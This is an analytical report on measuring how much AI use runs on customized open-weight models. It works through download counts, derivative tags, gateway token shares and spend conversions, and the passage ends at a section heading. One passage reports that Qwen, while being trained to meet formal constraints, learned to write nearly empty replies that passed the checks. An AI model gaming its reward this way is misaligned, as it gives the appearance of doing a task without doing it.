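# Forecasting how much AI use runs on customized open-weight models

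## What counts as customized open-weight use

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it. It stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights people can download. Developers that release such models include the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. A closed model's weights stay with its developer and the developer's authorised cloud partners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading systems closed and sell access to them.

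People who download a model can modify it, usually by training it further on their own data. Nobody has to register the download, the modification or the use, so researchers estimate the share of AI use that runs on modified models from partial records such as download counts, traffic logs and surveys. The share matters for AI safety mainly because retraining can remove the developer's safeguards from the weights, and because no outside company can switch off a model on someone else's machines. Most published figures cover all open-weight use. Only part of that use runs on modified models, and only part of the modified use runs without an outside host, so estimating either of these smaller quantities from a figure for open-weight use requires knowing the relevant fractions.

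"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of the open-model ecosystem, counts any weights on the download site Hugging Face as open-weight, whatever the licence. That rule is sensible for measuring use, since a restrictive licence does not stop the file from running.

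### Tokens, APIs and hosts

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. The software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* puts a token at roughly one word, though many words take two or more. Companies usually bill inference by the token and charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*.

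Most software reaches a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's computers. The host runs the model, returns the answer and charges for the tokens. Only a closed model's developer and its partners can host it, so only OpenAI and Microsoft Azure offered GPT-5 when Nagle and Yue wrote. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model. Companies such as Groq, Cerebras and Together AI do so commercially, and sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many models.

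Calling an open-weight model through an API is hosted use, whether the model's developer or another company runs the API. Self-hosted use means running the weights on hardware that the user controls, whether owned or rented. A rented graphics processor (GPU) in a data centre qualifies if the renter decides what runs on it.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text gives it general ability, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions or use tools. Anyone who has the weights can continue this training. A model counts as customized if someone has changed its weights this way after release. Writing long prompts or attaching a company's documents to each question does not count, because neither changes the weights. A developer's own updated release counts as a new model rather than a customized one.

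### Who changed the weights and who runs them

Two facts locate any case of open-weight use: whether somebody modified the weights, and who runs the model.

The coding tool Cursor, for example, includes a model called Composer 2. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot stated that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through a hosted training and inference platform run by a third company, Fireworks.

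T-Tech, by contrast, hosts its own model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and put it on an internal pool of GPUs, because data-residency rules often leave local models as the only option. Six months after rollout, the model handled 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications, half of the platform's traffic. Employees who use these applications host nothing themselves, but their use still counts as self-hosted because the test is whether the application's operator, here T-Tech, depends on an outside host.

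Some firms and individuals also run unmodified models on private hardware. jproxx's *Our Local AI Coding Stack* (2026) describes a firm that runs Qwen3.6-35B as a coding assistant on its own machines, and Eastwood notes that a powerful enough laptop can run an open model. Individuals also make their own versions of models. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) is one person's account of fine-tuning a Qwen model for coding tools.

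| Who runs the model | Weights as released | Weights modified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its developer | A DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own API | A lab tunes its open-weight model for one client and serves the result (hypothetical) |
| Another host | DeepSeek-V3 through one of sixteen providers | Composer 2 through Fireworks |
| The user's own servers | jproxx's coding assistant | T-Tech's retrained Qwen3-32B |
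| A personal device | A downloaded model on a laptop | A personal fine-tune of Qwen3.6 27B on a home computer |

People who use an open-weight model can still be under its provider's control. A programmer who calls DeepSeek's own API is using an open-weight model, but every request goes to DeepSeek's computers and is subject to its rules. In its platform terms, DeepSeek (2025) reserves the right to change, suspend or end the service, and to restrict or close the account of a customer who breaks the terms, without prior notice. It also commits to keeping records of suspected illegal activity and reporting it to the authorities. This control covers only DeepSeek's own service, so a customer who is cut off can use the same model through another host or download it.

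A closed model that a customer fine-tunes through its developer's API is customized but not open-weight, so it stays out of the count. The customer supplies training examples, while the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The developer can therefore retire the model, whereas Alibaba has no comparable way to retire T-Tech's copy of Qwen. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's self-serve fine-tuning closes to newcomers on May 7, 2026, to organizations that haven't recently used a fine-tuned model on July 2, and to new training jobs from everyone else on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. The shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 was October 23, 2026.

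### Which changes count

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so a model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 gigabytes of memory. Hivenet's *How to run Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 5090 with vLLM* (2026) explains that a high-end consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes can't hold the full model, but can hold a version that rounds most weights to four bits and needs about 22 gigabytes.

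The case for excluding quantization from customization is stronger than the case for including it. Quantization compresses a model by rounding its stored numbers. The user wants the original model's behaviour in less memory, and compression alone teaches the model nothing new. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends quantized versions for people with limited computing power, so counting them would class people as customizers just because they used a version that fits their hardware. Lambert and Brand also exclude re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two file formats for running models locally, from their count of derivatives (models that a hub lists as built from another model). The argument for inclusion is that rounding changes the stored numbers and, when coarse, can make a model noticeably worse. Someone who fine-tunes a model and then compresses it has still customized it.

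An adapter changes what a model does while leaving the original file untouched. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. One layer of a model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W, so that the layer now uses

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the trainer adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Adapters count as customization because the weights in effect during use are W′, which differ from W as a result of training.

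Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. A company can also resume pretraining on specialised text. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 on a large mix of data dominated by code, then on longer documents, and then ran a short round of supervised fine-tuning. All of this counts as customization because it further trains an existing model.

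Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring is the hard part. When Tsymboi and colleagues rewarded Qwen for meeting formal constraints on its answers, it learned to write nearly empty replies that passed the checks, so they had to add a penalty for poor quality. They ended up training three separate specialist models, one each for general work, following instructions and calling software tools.

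Merging then combined the three models. A merge computes new weights from those of several models. This one interpolated along an arc between two models' weights, then repeated the step with the third. The merged model scored 69.6 on T-Tech's in-house test, against 65.8 for a model about seven times its size. Merging involves no training, but a merge like this also counts as customization because it combines models that somebody trained after release and is meant to change behaviour.

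Hugging Face sorts derivatives under four labels, "adapter", "merge", "quantized" and "finetune", which the site infers or the uploader sets. All but "quantized" correspond to customization, though the match is imperfect in borderline cases. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on the output of its own R1 model and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. By the definition above, this is a customized Qwen, even for a user who downloads it and changes nothing. But Lambert and Brand list it, with 24.7 million downloads, among the mainline models. The definition also ignores the degree of customization, so a small adapter trained in an afternoon counts the same as Composer 2.

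### The accounting identity

AI use divides into market segments with very different habits, such as developers' own chat apps, API traffic and companies' private servers. For each segment i, let

- wᵢ be the segment's share of all AI use,
- oᵢ be the open-weight share of use within the segment,
- mᵢ be the fraction of that open-weight use that runs on customized models.

The quantity to estimate is then

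customized open-weight share = Σᵢ wᵢ · oᵢ · mᵢ

Measuring only self-hosted customized use adds a fourth factor to each term, hᵢ, the fraction of the segment's customized use that operators host themselves. The equation is true by construction because each factor's denominator is the previous factor's numerator, so everything cancels except customized use over total use. All factors must be in the same unit, because multiplying a segment weight in dollars by an open-weight share in tokens gives a meaningless result.

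Some invented numbers show why the segments need separate treatment.

| Segment | w | o | m | h | w·o | w·o·m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' own apps | 60% | 5% | 0% | n/a | 3% | 0% |
| Hosted API traffic | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Self-hosted use | 10% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

In this imaginary market, open-weight models handle 22% of use, customized ones 5.9%, and self-hosted customized ones 5%. An analyst who could observe only the API traffic, where 10% of use is on modified models, might apply that fraction to the whole 22% and get 2.2%, well under half the true 5.9%. Most of the customized use is in the smallest segment, which is also the hardest to observe.

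### What the share is a share of

The measured share of the same activity depends on the unit, even within a single population. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 open-weight models ran 29% of tokens on Vercel's gateway and accounted for just under 4% of spend, while about one in eight enterprise customers had one in production. These shares differ partly because Vercel counts four labs that serve their own models for tokens and spend, but open-weight models from any provider for customers.

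Requests range in size from a one-line question to a single step in a long programming job with thousands of lines of code attached. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is meant for long autonomous tasks, uses about twelve times as many tokens per request as the earlier K2.5. Customers who switch to such a model can therefore use many times as many tokens without sending more requests.

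The shares of people using open and closed models overlap. In a 2026 developer survey that Mozilla reports, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Such a survey also counts someone who tries a model once a month the same as someone whose software calls it all day.

The computing power a model uses per token depends on its active parameters, the ones that take part in processing each token. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Lambert and Brand point out that DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones. It therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its 32 billion. If customized models tend to be small, their share of computing power will be lower than their share of tokens. Outsiders can seldom calculate this share of computing power, because developers of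 leading closed models rarely disclose parameter counts.

Measuring customized open-weight use by spending has a particular weakness, because self-hosted use has no price per token. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which includes a retrained and self-hosted Qwen model for detecting payment fraud, describes self-hosting as trading per-request charges for predictable GPU capacity. Pallet (2026) describes the cost of its own fine-tuned model as a step function that stays fixed until a machine is full, and estimates that self-hosting saves money once a company would otherwise spend more than roughly $750 a day on a leading commercial model. Spending on self-hosting goes to hardware or cloud bills, so a tally of what companies pay for model access will miss it.

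Tokens are the best common unit for measuring AI use because private servers process them just as APIs do, and gateways routinely record them. But they are an uneven measure. T-Tech gave its model a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) with more Cyrillic vocabulary. Tsymboi and colleagues found it more efficient than the original, so the same Russian text can now count as less use. Also, a token used to sort customer emails counts as much as one used on difficult code.

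### From token share to spend share

Some sources report only tokens and others only money, so comparing them takes a conversion. Suppose customers buy T tokens in all. Let o be the open-weight share of those tokens, p₁ the average price of an open-weight token and p₂ the average price of a closed one. Customers then spend o·T·p₁ on open-weight models and (1−o)·T·p₂ on closed ones. Dividing open-weight spending by the total, T cancels, and the open-weight spend share is

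s = o·p₁ / (o·p₁ + (1−o)·p₂)

Suppose open-weight models process 40% of tokens at an average of $0.50 per million, and closed models process the rest at an average of $4. For every million tokens sold, customers pay $0.20 for open-weight models and $2.40 for closed models. Open-weight models' share of spending is then 0.20/2.60, or 7.7%.

Only the ratio of the two prices matters, as the odds show: s/(1−s) = o/(1−o) × p₁/p₂. Dividing the spend odds by the price ratio gives the token odds. When the spend share is low, converting it to a token share magnifies errors, because one or two percentage points of spend can correspond to many points of tokens.

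The average prices must weight each model by its tokens, and the result depends on how prices and shares are measured. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models had an average token share of 20.67% on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, at prices averaging 15.66% of closed ones. From these figures, the formula gives a spend share of 3.9%, while their own calculation gave 4.18%. The small gap is unsurprising because they compared prices on input tokens alone but computed revenue from input and output tokens together, and because an average of weekly shares need not equal a share computed from averages. Eastwood quotes prices from the same research of 23 cents per million tokens for open-weight models and $1.86 for closed ones, with which the formula gives 3.1%.

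The price ratio also changes over time. Solving the formula for the ratio using Vercel's token and spend shares gives about 0.10 in June 2026 and 0.17 in July, when customers took up more expensive open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Using June's ratio for July would have given an open-weight spend share of about 5%, but the actual share was 8.6%. The formula also covers only tokens that are sold, so it would leave T-Tech's 116 million monthly requests out of both the numerator and the denominator.

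## Model downloads and public fine-tunes

People who run a model privately usually download the weights from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing model files. Its download counts therefore reflect some of the self-hosted use that token sales don't include. Many people who modify a model also upload the result there, so Hugging Face has the most detailed public record of customization.

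### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model's repository, or folder, on Hugging Face often splits the weights across several files. To avoid counting every file, Hugging Face tracks requests for one small file, by default config.json, which describes the model's structure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, including HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching it. A program that only checks whether its saved copy is current can therefore add to the total. Each GGUF file is a complete model, so Hugging Face counts requests for all of them, and someone who copies a repository with five GGUF versions adds five downloads.

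The daily download figures that Hugging Face gives publishers include repeat downloads by the same user. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used five years of the company's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day.

Neither count measures how much a model is used. Programmers often test their code automatically, and some of these tests download a model each time they run. Tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M, which Longpre and colleagues note sees minimal actual use. A test that runs fifty times a day would add 18,250 downloads a year to a raw count. If the requests all came from one user, the stricter count would still record 365.

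T-Tech's retrained Qwen3-32B handles 116 million requests a month, but a company in its position can download the original weights once and copy them between its own machines. Hugging Face's public download counter would then show one download of the unmodified model. If the company kept its retrained version private, Hugging Face would have no record of it.

Cloud providers can also keep a copy of a popular model and serve it to customers from their own storage. Ten thousand customers could then use that copy without sending Hugging Face another request. Lambert and Brand give this caching as one reason downloads understate the popularity of some models.

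### A growing hub with few busy models

AI World (2025) calculated that Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022 to reach one million models, and only 335 more to reach two million. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public repositories by August 2026, up from 2.43 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the company's own report on activity since January.

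The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of public models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. The most downloaded models are often old and small. Thirteen of the top 25 date from 2022, and none were published in 2026. The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers that software can compare, for example to search documents, but they don't generate text.

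Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. When Hugging Face (2026) announced its report, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, it said that small models "still dominate real-world usage". Download counts can't establish that, because an automated test can download a tiny model more times than all the companies running a huge model download theirs. According to The AI Wire, the report itself says that activity on the hub does not measure API use, private deployments or market share.

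Even simple statistics about the hub depend on the counting method. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025. In the newer report, a year later, 14.4% of models were above that threshold, or only about 426,000. Lifetime downloads shouldn't fall, so the two figures were almost certainly counted differently.

Another figure seems to have changed meaning as people repeated it. Hugging Face (2026) states in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they chose by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. If the later figure comes from theirs, it greatly exaggerates how concentrated downloads are.

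### The ATOM Report

Lambert and Brand avoid some of this noise by tracking only about 1,500 prominent models that were released after ChatGPT and that both accept and produce text. This excludes image generators and embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

Lambert and Brand's download series combines two sources. Hugging Face supplied monthly download history for the leading developers, including Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team, Mistral and DeepSeek, from November 2023 to July 10, 2025. Since early July 2025, they have run a program that records every public model's all-time download total daily. From August onward, they add each month's increase in that total to the historical figure.

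The download history contained large spikes that they could not explain, so they filtered it with a test based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the daily values. In its usual form, the test flags any day that lies more than a set multiple of that spread beyond the middle half, and they set the multiple at 2.5. If a model had between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of days, the spread would be 4,000 and the test would flag any day above 24,000. They did not filter data from August 2025 onward.

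The resulting totals, which assign each model to the region where its developer has its headquarters, are as follows.

| Region | Cumulative downloads, March 2025 | Cumulative downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9× |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1× |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5× |
| Total | 339 million | 2.04 billion | 6× |

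Joining the two series probably makes growth look faster than it was. If spikes kept occurring after July 2025, the later months include spikes of the kind that were filtered out of the earlier ones. The daily program also covers every developer, while the history covers only the leading ones. Comparisons between regions are more reliable because the same rule applies to every region within each period. Lambert and Brand date China's overtaking of the United States to late July 2025, within three weeks of the end of the filtered series, so the exact date means little. But the gap then grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million, which is hard to explain by the change of method alone.

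Automated downloads may still account for part of China's lead. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the 71.2 million of the next eight major developers combined. Six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other developers combined. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated tests download small models most, and nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many of these downloads came from tests.

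All-time download totals can go down. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user's June post on Hugging Face's forum, reported that the total for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's had fallen by 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue and that its team was working on it. The ATOM series ends in March, before these drops, but any continuation that subtracts one day's total from the next could produce negative download counts.

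#### Two totals that don't match

Lambert and Brand report "over 3 billion" downloads of their tracked models between November 2023 and March 2026. They also give a cumulative total of 2.04 billion by March 2026, the sum of the three regions in the table. They do not explain the difference of about a billion.

The larger number might include the spikes that the filter removed, or models from developers outside the regional classification. It might also come from a later reading of the download counters. The ten most downloaded models in each of the seven size classes already had about 2.35 billion downloads in total on May 23, 2026, so all 1,500 together could easily have passed 3 billion by then. The two totals can't be reconciled using the published method. The 2.04 billion figure is better for comparing regions because it comes with a breakdown.

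Other totals differ even more. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. That is an average of more than 500 million a month, over three times Lambert and Brand's figure for Qwen in February. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand count 476 million for all Llama models since November 2023. Some totals may include copies that other people uploaded, and Alibaba's may include downloads from other hubs.

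#### Model size and relative adoption

About 75% of the tracked downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, including 33.8% to models with 7 to 9 billion. In the top-ten lists from May 2026, 76% of downloads went to models below 10 billion parameters and about 5% to models above 250 billion.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for this by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

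RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has received t days after release, and C₁₀ is the number that the tenth-placed model in the same size class, b, had at that age. The benchmark is the tenth-placed model rather than the average because one hugely popular model could distort an average. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of this benchmark. Models are compared with it at seven ages, from 7 to 365 days.

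Sixty days after release, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads and OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B had 6.5 million. The tenth-placed model in Qwen3.5-4B's size class had 1.5 million, while the tenth-placed model in GPT-OSS 120B's class had only about 475,000. Their scores, which compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth-placed model in its class, were 4.09 for Qwen3.5-4B and 13.68 for GPT-OSS 120B, so GPT-OSS 120B was much further ahead of its peers.

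The correction can't remove errors in the counts themselves. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, for a score of 0.59, but the list from May 23, 2026, when the model was less than 180 days old, shows 16 million. Either downloads rose about twenty-five-fold in under three months, or the two figures come from different counts. The early score would not have been a good guide to the later total in either case.

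### Tracing derivatives through tags

A derivative's page can include a base_model tag that names its parent, such as "base_model:Qwen/Qwen3-8B". Following these tags from model to model produces a family tree.

Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF and MLX files. They count any other derivative only if its parent is on their list and it has more than five lifetime downloads. The download threshold removes many uploads that only their makers have used, but they attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past the filter.

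Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Chinese models together had 70% in February 2026, which leaves about one percentage point for all other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Qwen comes in many small sizes, which are far cheaper to retrain than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's flagship models.

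The 69% is a share of repositories, so a hobbyist's adapter with six downloads counts as much as a model that runs a hospital's records system. The denominator also contains only tagged derivatives of the tracked models. Qwen derivatives make up a much smaller share of the whole hub's growth. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year. That is roughly 38,000 to 45,000 in total, or 7% to 8% of the hub's growth of 530,000 repositories, assuming the growth figure covers the same months.

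Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. The Qwen count was 2.6 times the count for all of Meta's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Rai. Hugging Face's count is easier to interpret because it covers one known site, but it isn't a count of customized models. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF file format, only 54 of them by Qwen's own team. If these are part of the 151,448, then at least 18.8% of Qwen's derivatives are file format conversions.

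Large companies also build on other developers' weights. The AI Wire reports that most American models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters started from Chinese models. These releases count as customized models.

#### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collects the tags and descriptions of 1.86 million models, nearly all of those then public on Hugging Face. It draws family trees that link each model to the fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions made directly from it. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions come directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

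Across the hub, they found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, and 40,922 chains in which a fine-tune's parent is itself a fine-tune. Each fine-tune in their trees has one parent, so about 21% of the fine-tunes had at least two documented rounds of training after the original release, and about 6% had three or more. A few trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but most fine-tunes were trained directly from an original model.

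Model descriptions get worse from parent to child. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model's training and uses, is on average about twice as long as its child's. Around 30% of derivatives have a card that mentions automatic generation. The licence also changes in about 15% of the 320,065 parent–child links for which both licences are known. For instance, models under Google's restrictive Gemma licence most often have children under the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. The uploader may have no right to make such a change, so a licence listed on the hub is weak evidence of what the original developer allows.

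The trees contain only relationships that uploaders or their software recorded. A fine-tune without a recorded link looks like an original model, so 191,072 is a minimum for public fine-tuning at the time. A link shows that someone made a model but not whether anyone uses it, and most models on the hub have few downloads.

### Downloads of modified models

Longpre and colleagues come closer to measuring how often people download modified models. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Because tags are often missing, they paid trained annotators to read model cards and papers for the 2,875 models in their sample of each week's most downloaded models. The annotators recorded each model's training methods and any parent model.

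Models made by supervised fine-tuning of an earlier model accounted for 21% of downloads in this sample, those made by continued pretraining for 16%, and those made by quantization for 4%. Seven percent of downloads were of models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification.

Fine-tuning and continued pretraining add up to 37%, which is too high to use as m, the fraction of open-weight use that runs on customized models. The annotators counted a model as derived whenever it had inherited weights and undergone further training, even if the same developer made the original model too. For example, they counted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, as a derivative, but here it counts as an original release.

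The sample also leaves out private fine-tunes and the many less popular public ones, which makes the 37% figure too low. It mixes language models with image generators, speech recognizers and text classifiers. Only 22% of the sample's downloads are of models that generate text, and fine-tuning may be much more or less common among those. The net effect of these errors is unknown, so 37% is neither an upper nor a lower limit for m.

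Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the group of methods that includes LoRA, rose from 6.5% of downloads in 2024 to 8.8% in 2025. Quantization, which compresses models, grew faster, from 3.8% to 12.2%, while merging stayed slightly above 1%. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of the downloads of models less than a year old. They mainly convert other people's models into formats that run efficiently, often on personal computers, so their popularity suggests a lot of self-hosted use of models that nobody has retrained.

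Longpre and colleagues rank developers and countries using only downloads from the first year after a model's creation, because old software keeps fetching old models. In a later revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they also tried a six-month limit and no limit. In all three cases, downloads became less concentrated and then more concentrated again in 2025, but without a limit, old embedding and classification models counted for noticeably more. They treat downloads as a proxy for relative attention and reuse, and note that downloads do not directly measure deployment or API calls.

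### Do downloads follow use?

Lambert and Brand accept that bots inflate download counts and that the counts miss private copies. They argue that all available usage data still correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. They give no correlation coefficient, but their figures allow a rough test of this claim.

The claim holds up well when comparing regions. Between March 2025 and March 2026, China's share of cumulative downloads rose from 29% to 56%. Its share of new derivatives reached 70%. On OpenRouter, the gateway that supplied the usage data, Chinese models went from 2.8% of open-model tokens to over 70% in fourteen months. All three measures show Chinese models taking the lead, though by different margins.

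Download counts are a poor measure of how much individual developers' models are used. Llama models gained about 152 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, although Meta's recorded share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens had fallen to zero by August 2025. The data contain only each month's top ten open models, so some use of Llama may be missing. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and handled 27.2% of the tokens by January, with no corresponding rise in downloads. DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens that month, more than any other developer, but only 128 million cumulative downloads, far fewer than Qwen or Llama.

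Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because it covers a limited range of models and users, so they would blame some of the mismatches between its data and downloads on OpenRouter. Their objection is fair. OpenRouter can't observe self-hosted use, so the mismatches don't prove that downloads are wrong about it. But the objection also weakens Lambert and Brand's reply, because if OpenRouter is a poor guide to private use, its agreement with downloads on regional trends is weak evidence that downloads track that use.

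Even if downloads correlated perfectly with use among open-weight models, they could not give o, the open-weight share in each market segment, because closed models have no downloads. If every Qwen download stood for exactly a million tokens, the hub's data would give Qwen's total use but not its fraction of all AI use. The hub also lacks private fine-tunes, which makes its data less reliable for estimating m, the customized fraction.

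Hub data are most useful for identifying which models people build on. Counts of repositories, family trees and downloads all have different faults, but based on the derivative figures, Qwen almost certainly replaced Llama as the usual starting point for public fine-tuning of language models between 2024 and 2026. Private fine-tuners may well make similar choices, since they can download the same models and face the same hardware costs, but hub data can't confirm this.

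## Token counts from model-routing services

Gateways, unlike hubs, handle closed models as well as open-weight ones, and they count the tokens each model processes. OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks publish figures from their gateways. All three recorded steep growth in open-weight use during 2026, but the latest open-weight share ranges from about 31% at Databricks to more than 70% at Vercel.

### What a gateway does

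A programmer who wants models from five developers would normally need five accounts and five secret keys. A gateway replaces them with one key and one web address, according to TanStack's guide *Vercel AI Gateway*. The gateway forwards each request to a company that hosts the model named in it, returns the answer and charges the customer's account. Trying another model usually means changing only the name in the request. If the first host fails, the gateway can send the request to a second one. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that this happened with about 3.5% of requests.

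To bill customers, a gateway must record which model handled each request and how many tokens it used. Vercel's *Observability added to AI Gateway alpha* announced that customers could look up their requests by model and see what each would cost. The published shares are calculated by totaling such records across all customers. The records identify the model a customer asked for, but not how it was trained.

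Different gateways attract different customers. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes OpenRouter as a kind of wholesale exchange, where developers look through many models for the cheapest useful one and pay a fee of roughly 5%. Vercel mainly serves teams that already build their applications on its platform. Large companies often prefer a gateway they run themselves, such as Kong's, to control which employees and systems call which models. Those companies' logs are private, so the public figures come mostly from customers who didn't need that control.

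### OpenRouter

Open-weight models averaged about 21% of tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Nagle and Yue. *State of AI*, OpenRouter's study of its own traffic, puts the share at about a third in late 2025, classing models by whether their weights are public. By June 2026 the share was 69.1%, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz, who counted only models that OpenRouter's rankings list by name.

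*OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which covers the ten largest labs and about 6 trillion tokens a day, finds that a 60–40 split in favour of closed models in March had reversed by mid-June. Its open-weight share is nine points lower than Tunguz's figure for the same month, but both counts have open-weight models well ahead. The choice of labs could account for the difference.

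OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists the most used models each week. The last column below is calculated from the percentage changes.

| Model | Developer | Tokens, week to December 7, 2026 | Change | Previous week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 77.8 trillion | −28% | 108 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 13.0 trillion | −3% | 13.4 trillion |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 12.6 trillion | +9% | 11.6 trillion |
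| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9.8 trillion | +46% | 6.7 trillion |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent | 8.6 trillion | −65% | 24.4 trillion |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 7.4 trillion | +3% | 7.2 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 5.0 trillion | +7% | 4.7 trillion |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 4.6 trillion | −3% | 4.8 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | Nvidia | 4.6 trillion | +3% | 4.4 trillion |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 3.7 trillion | −16% | 4.4 trillion |

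Two of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, are closed. They processed 12% of the ten models' 147 trillion tokens. The other eight, which processed 88%, come from developers that usually publish their weights. The 88% doesn't measure the open-weight share of all OpenRouter tokens, because many closed models rank below tenth place.

#### One model with half the tokens

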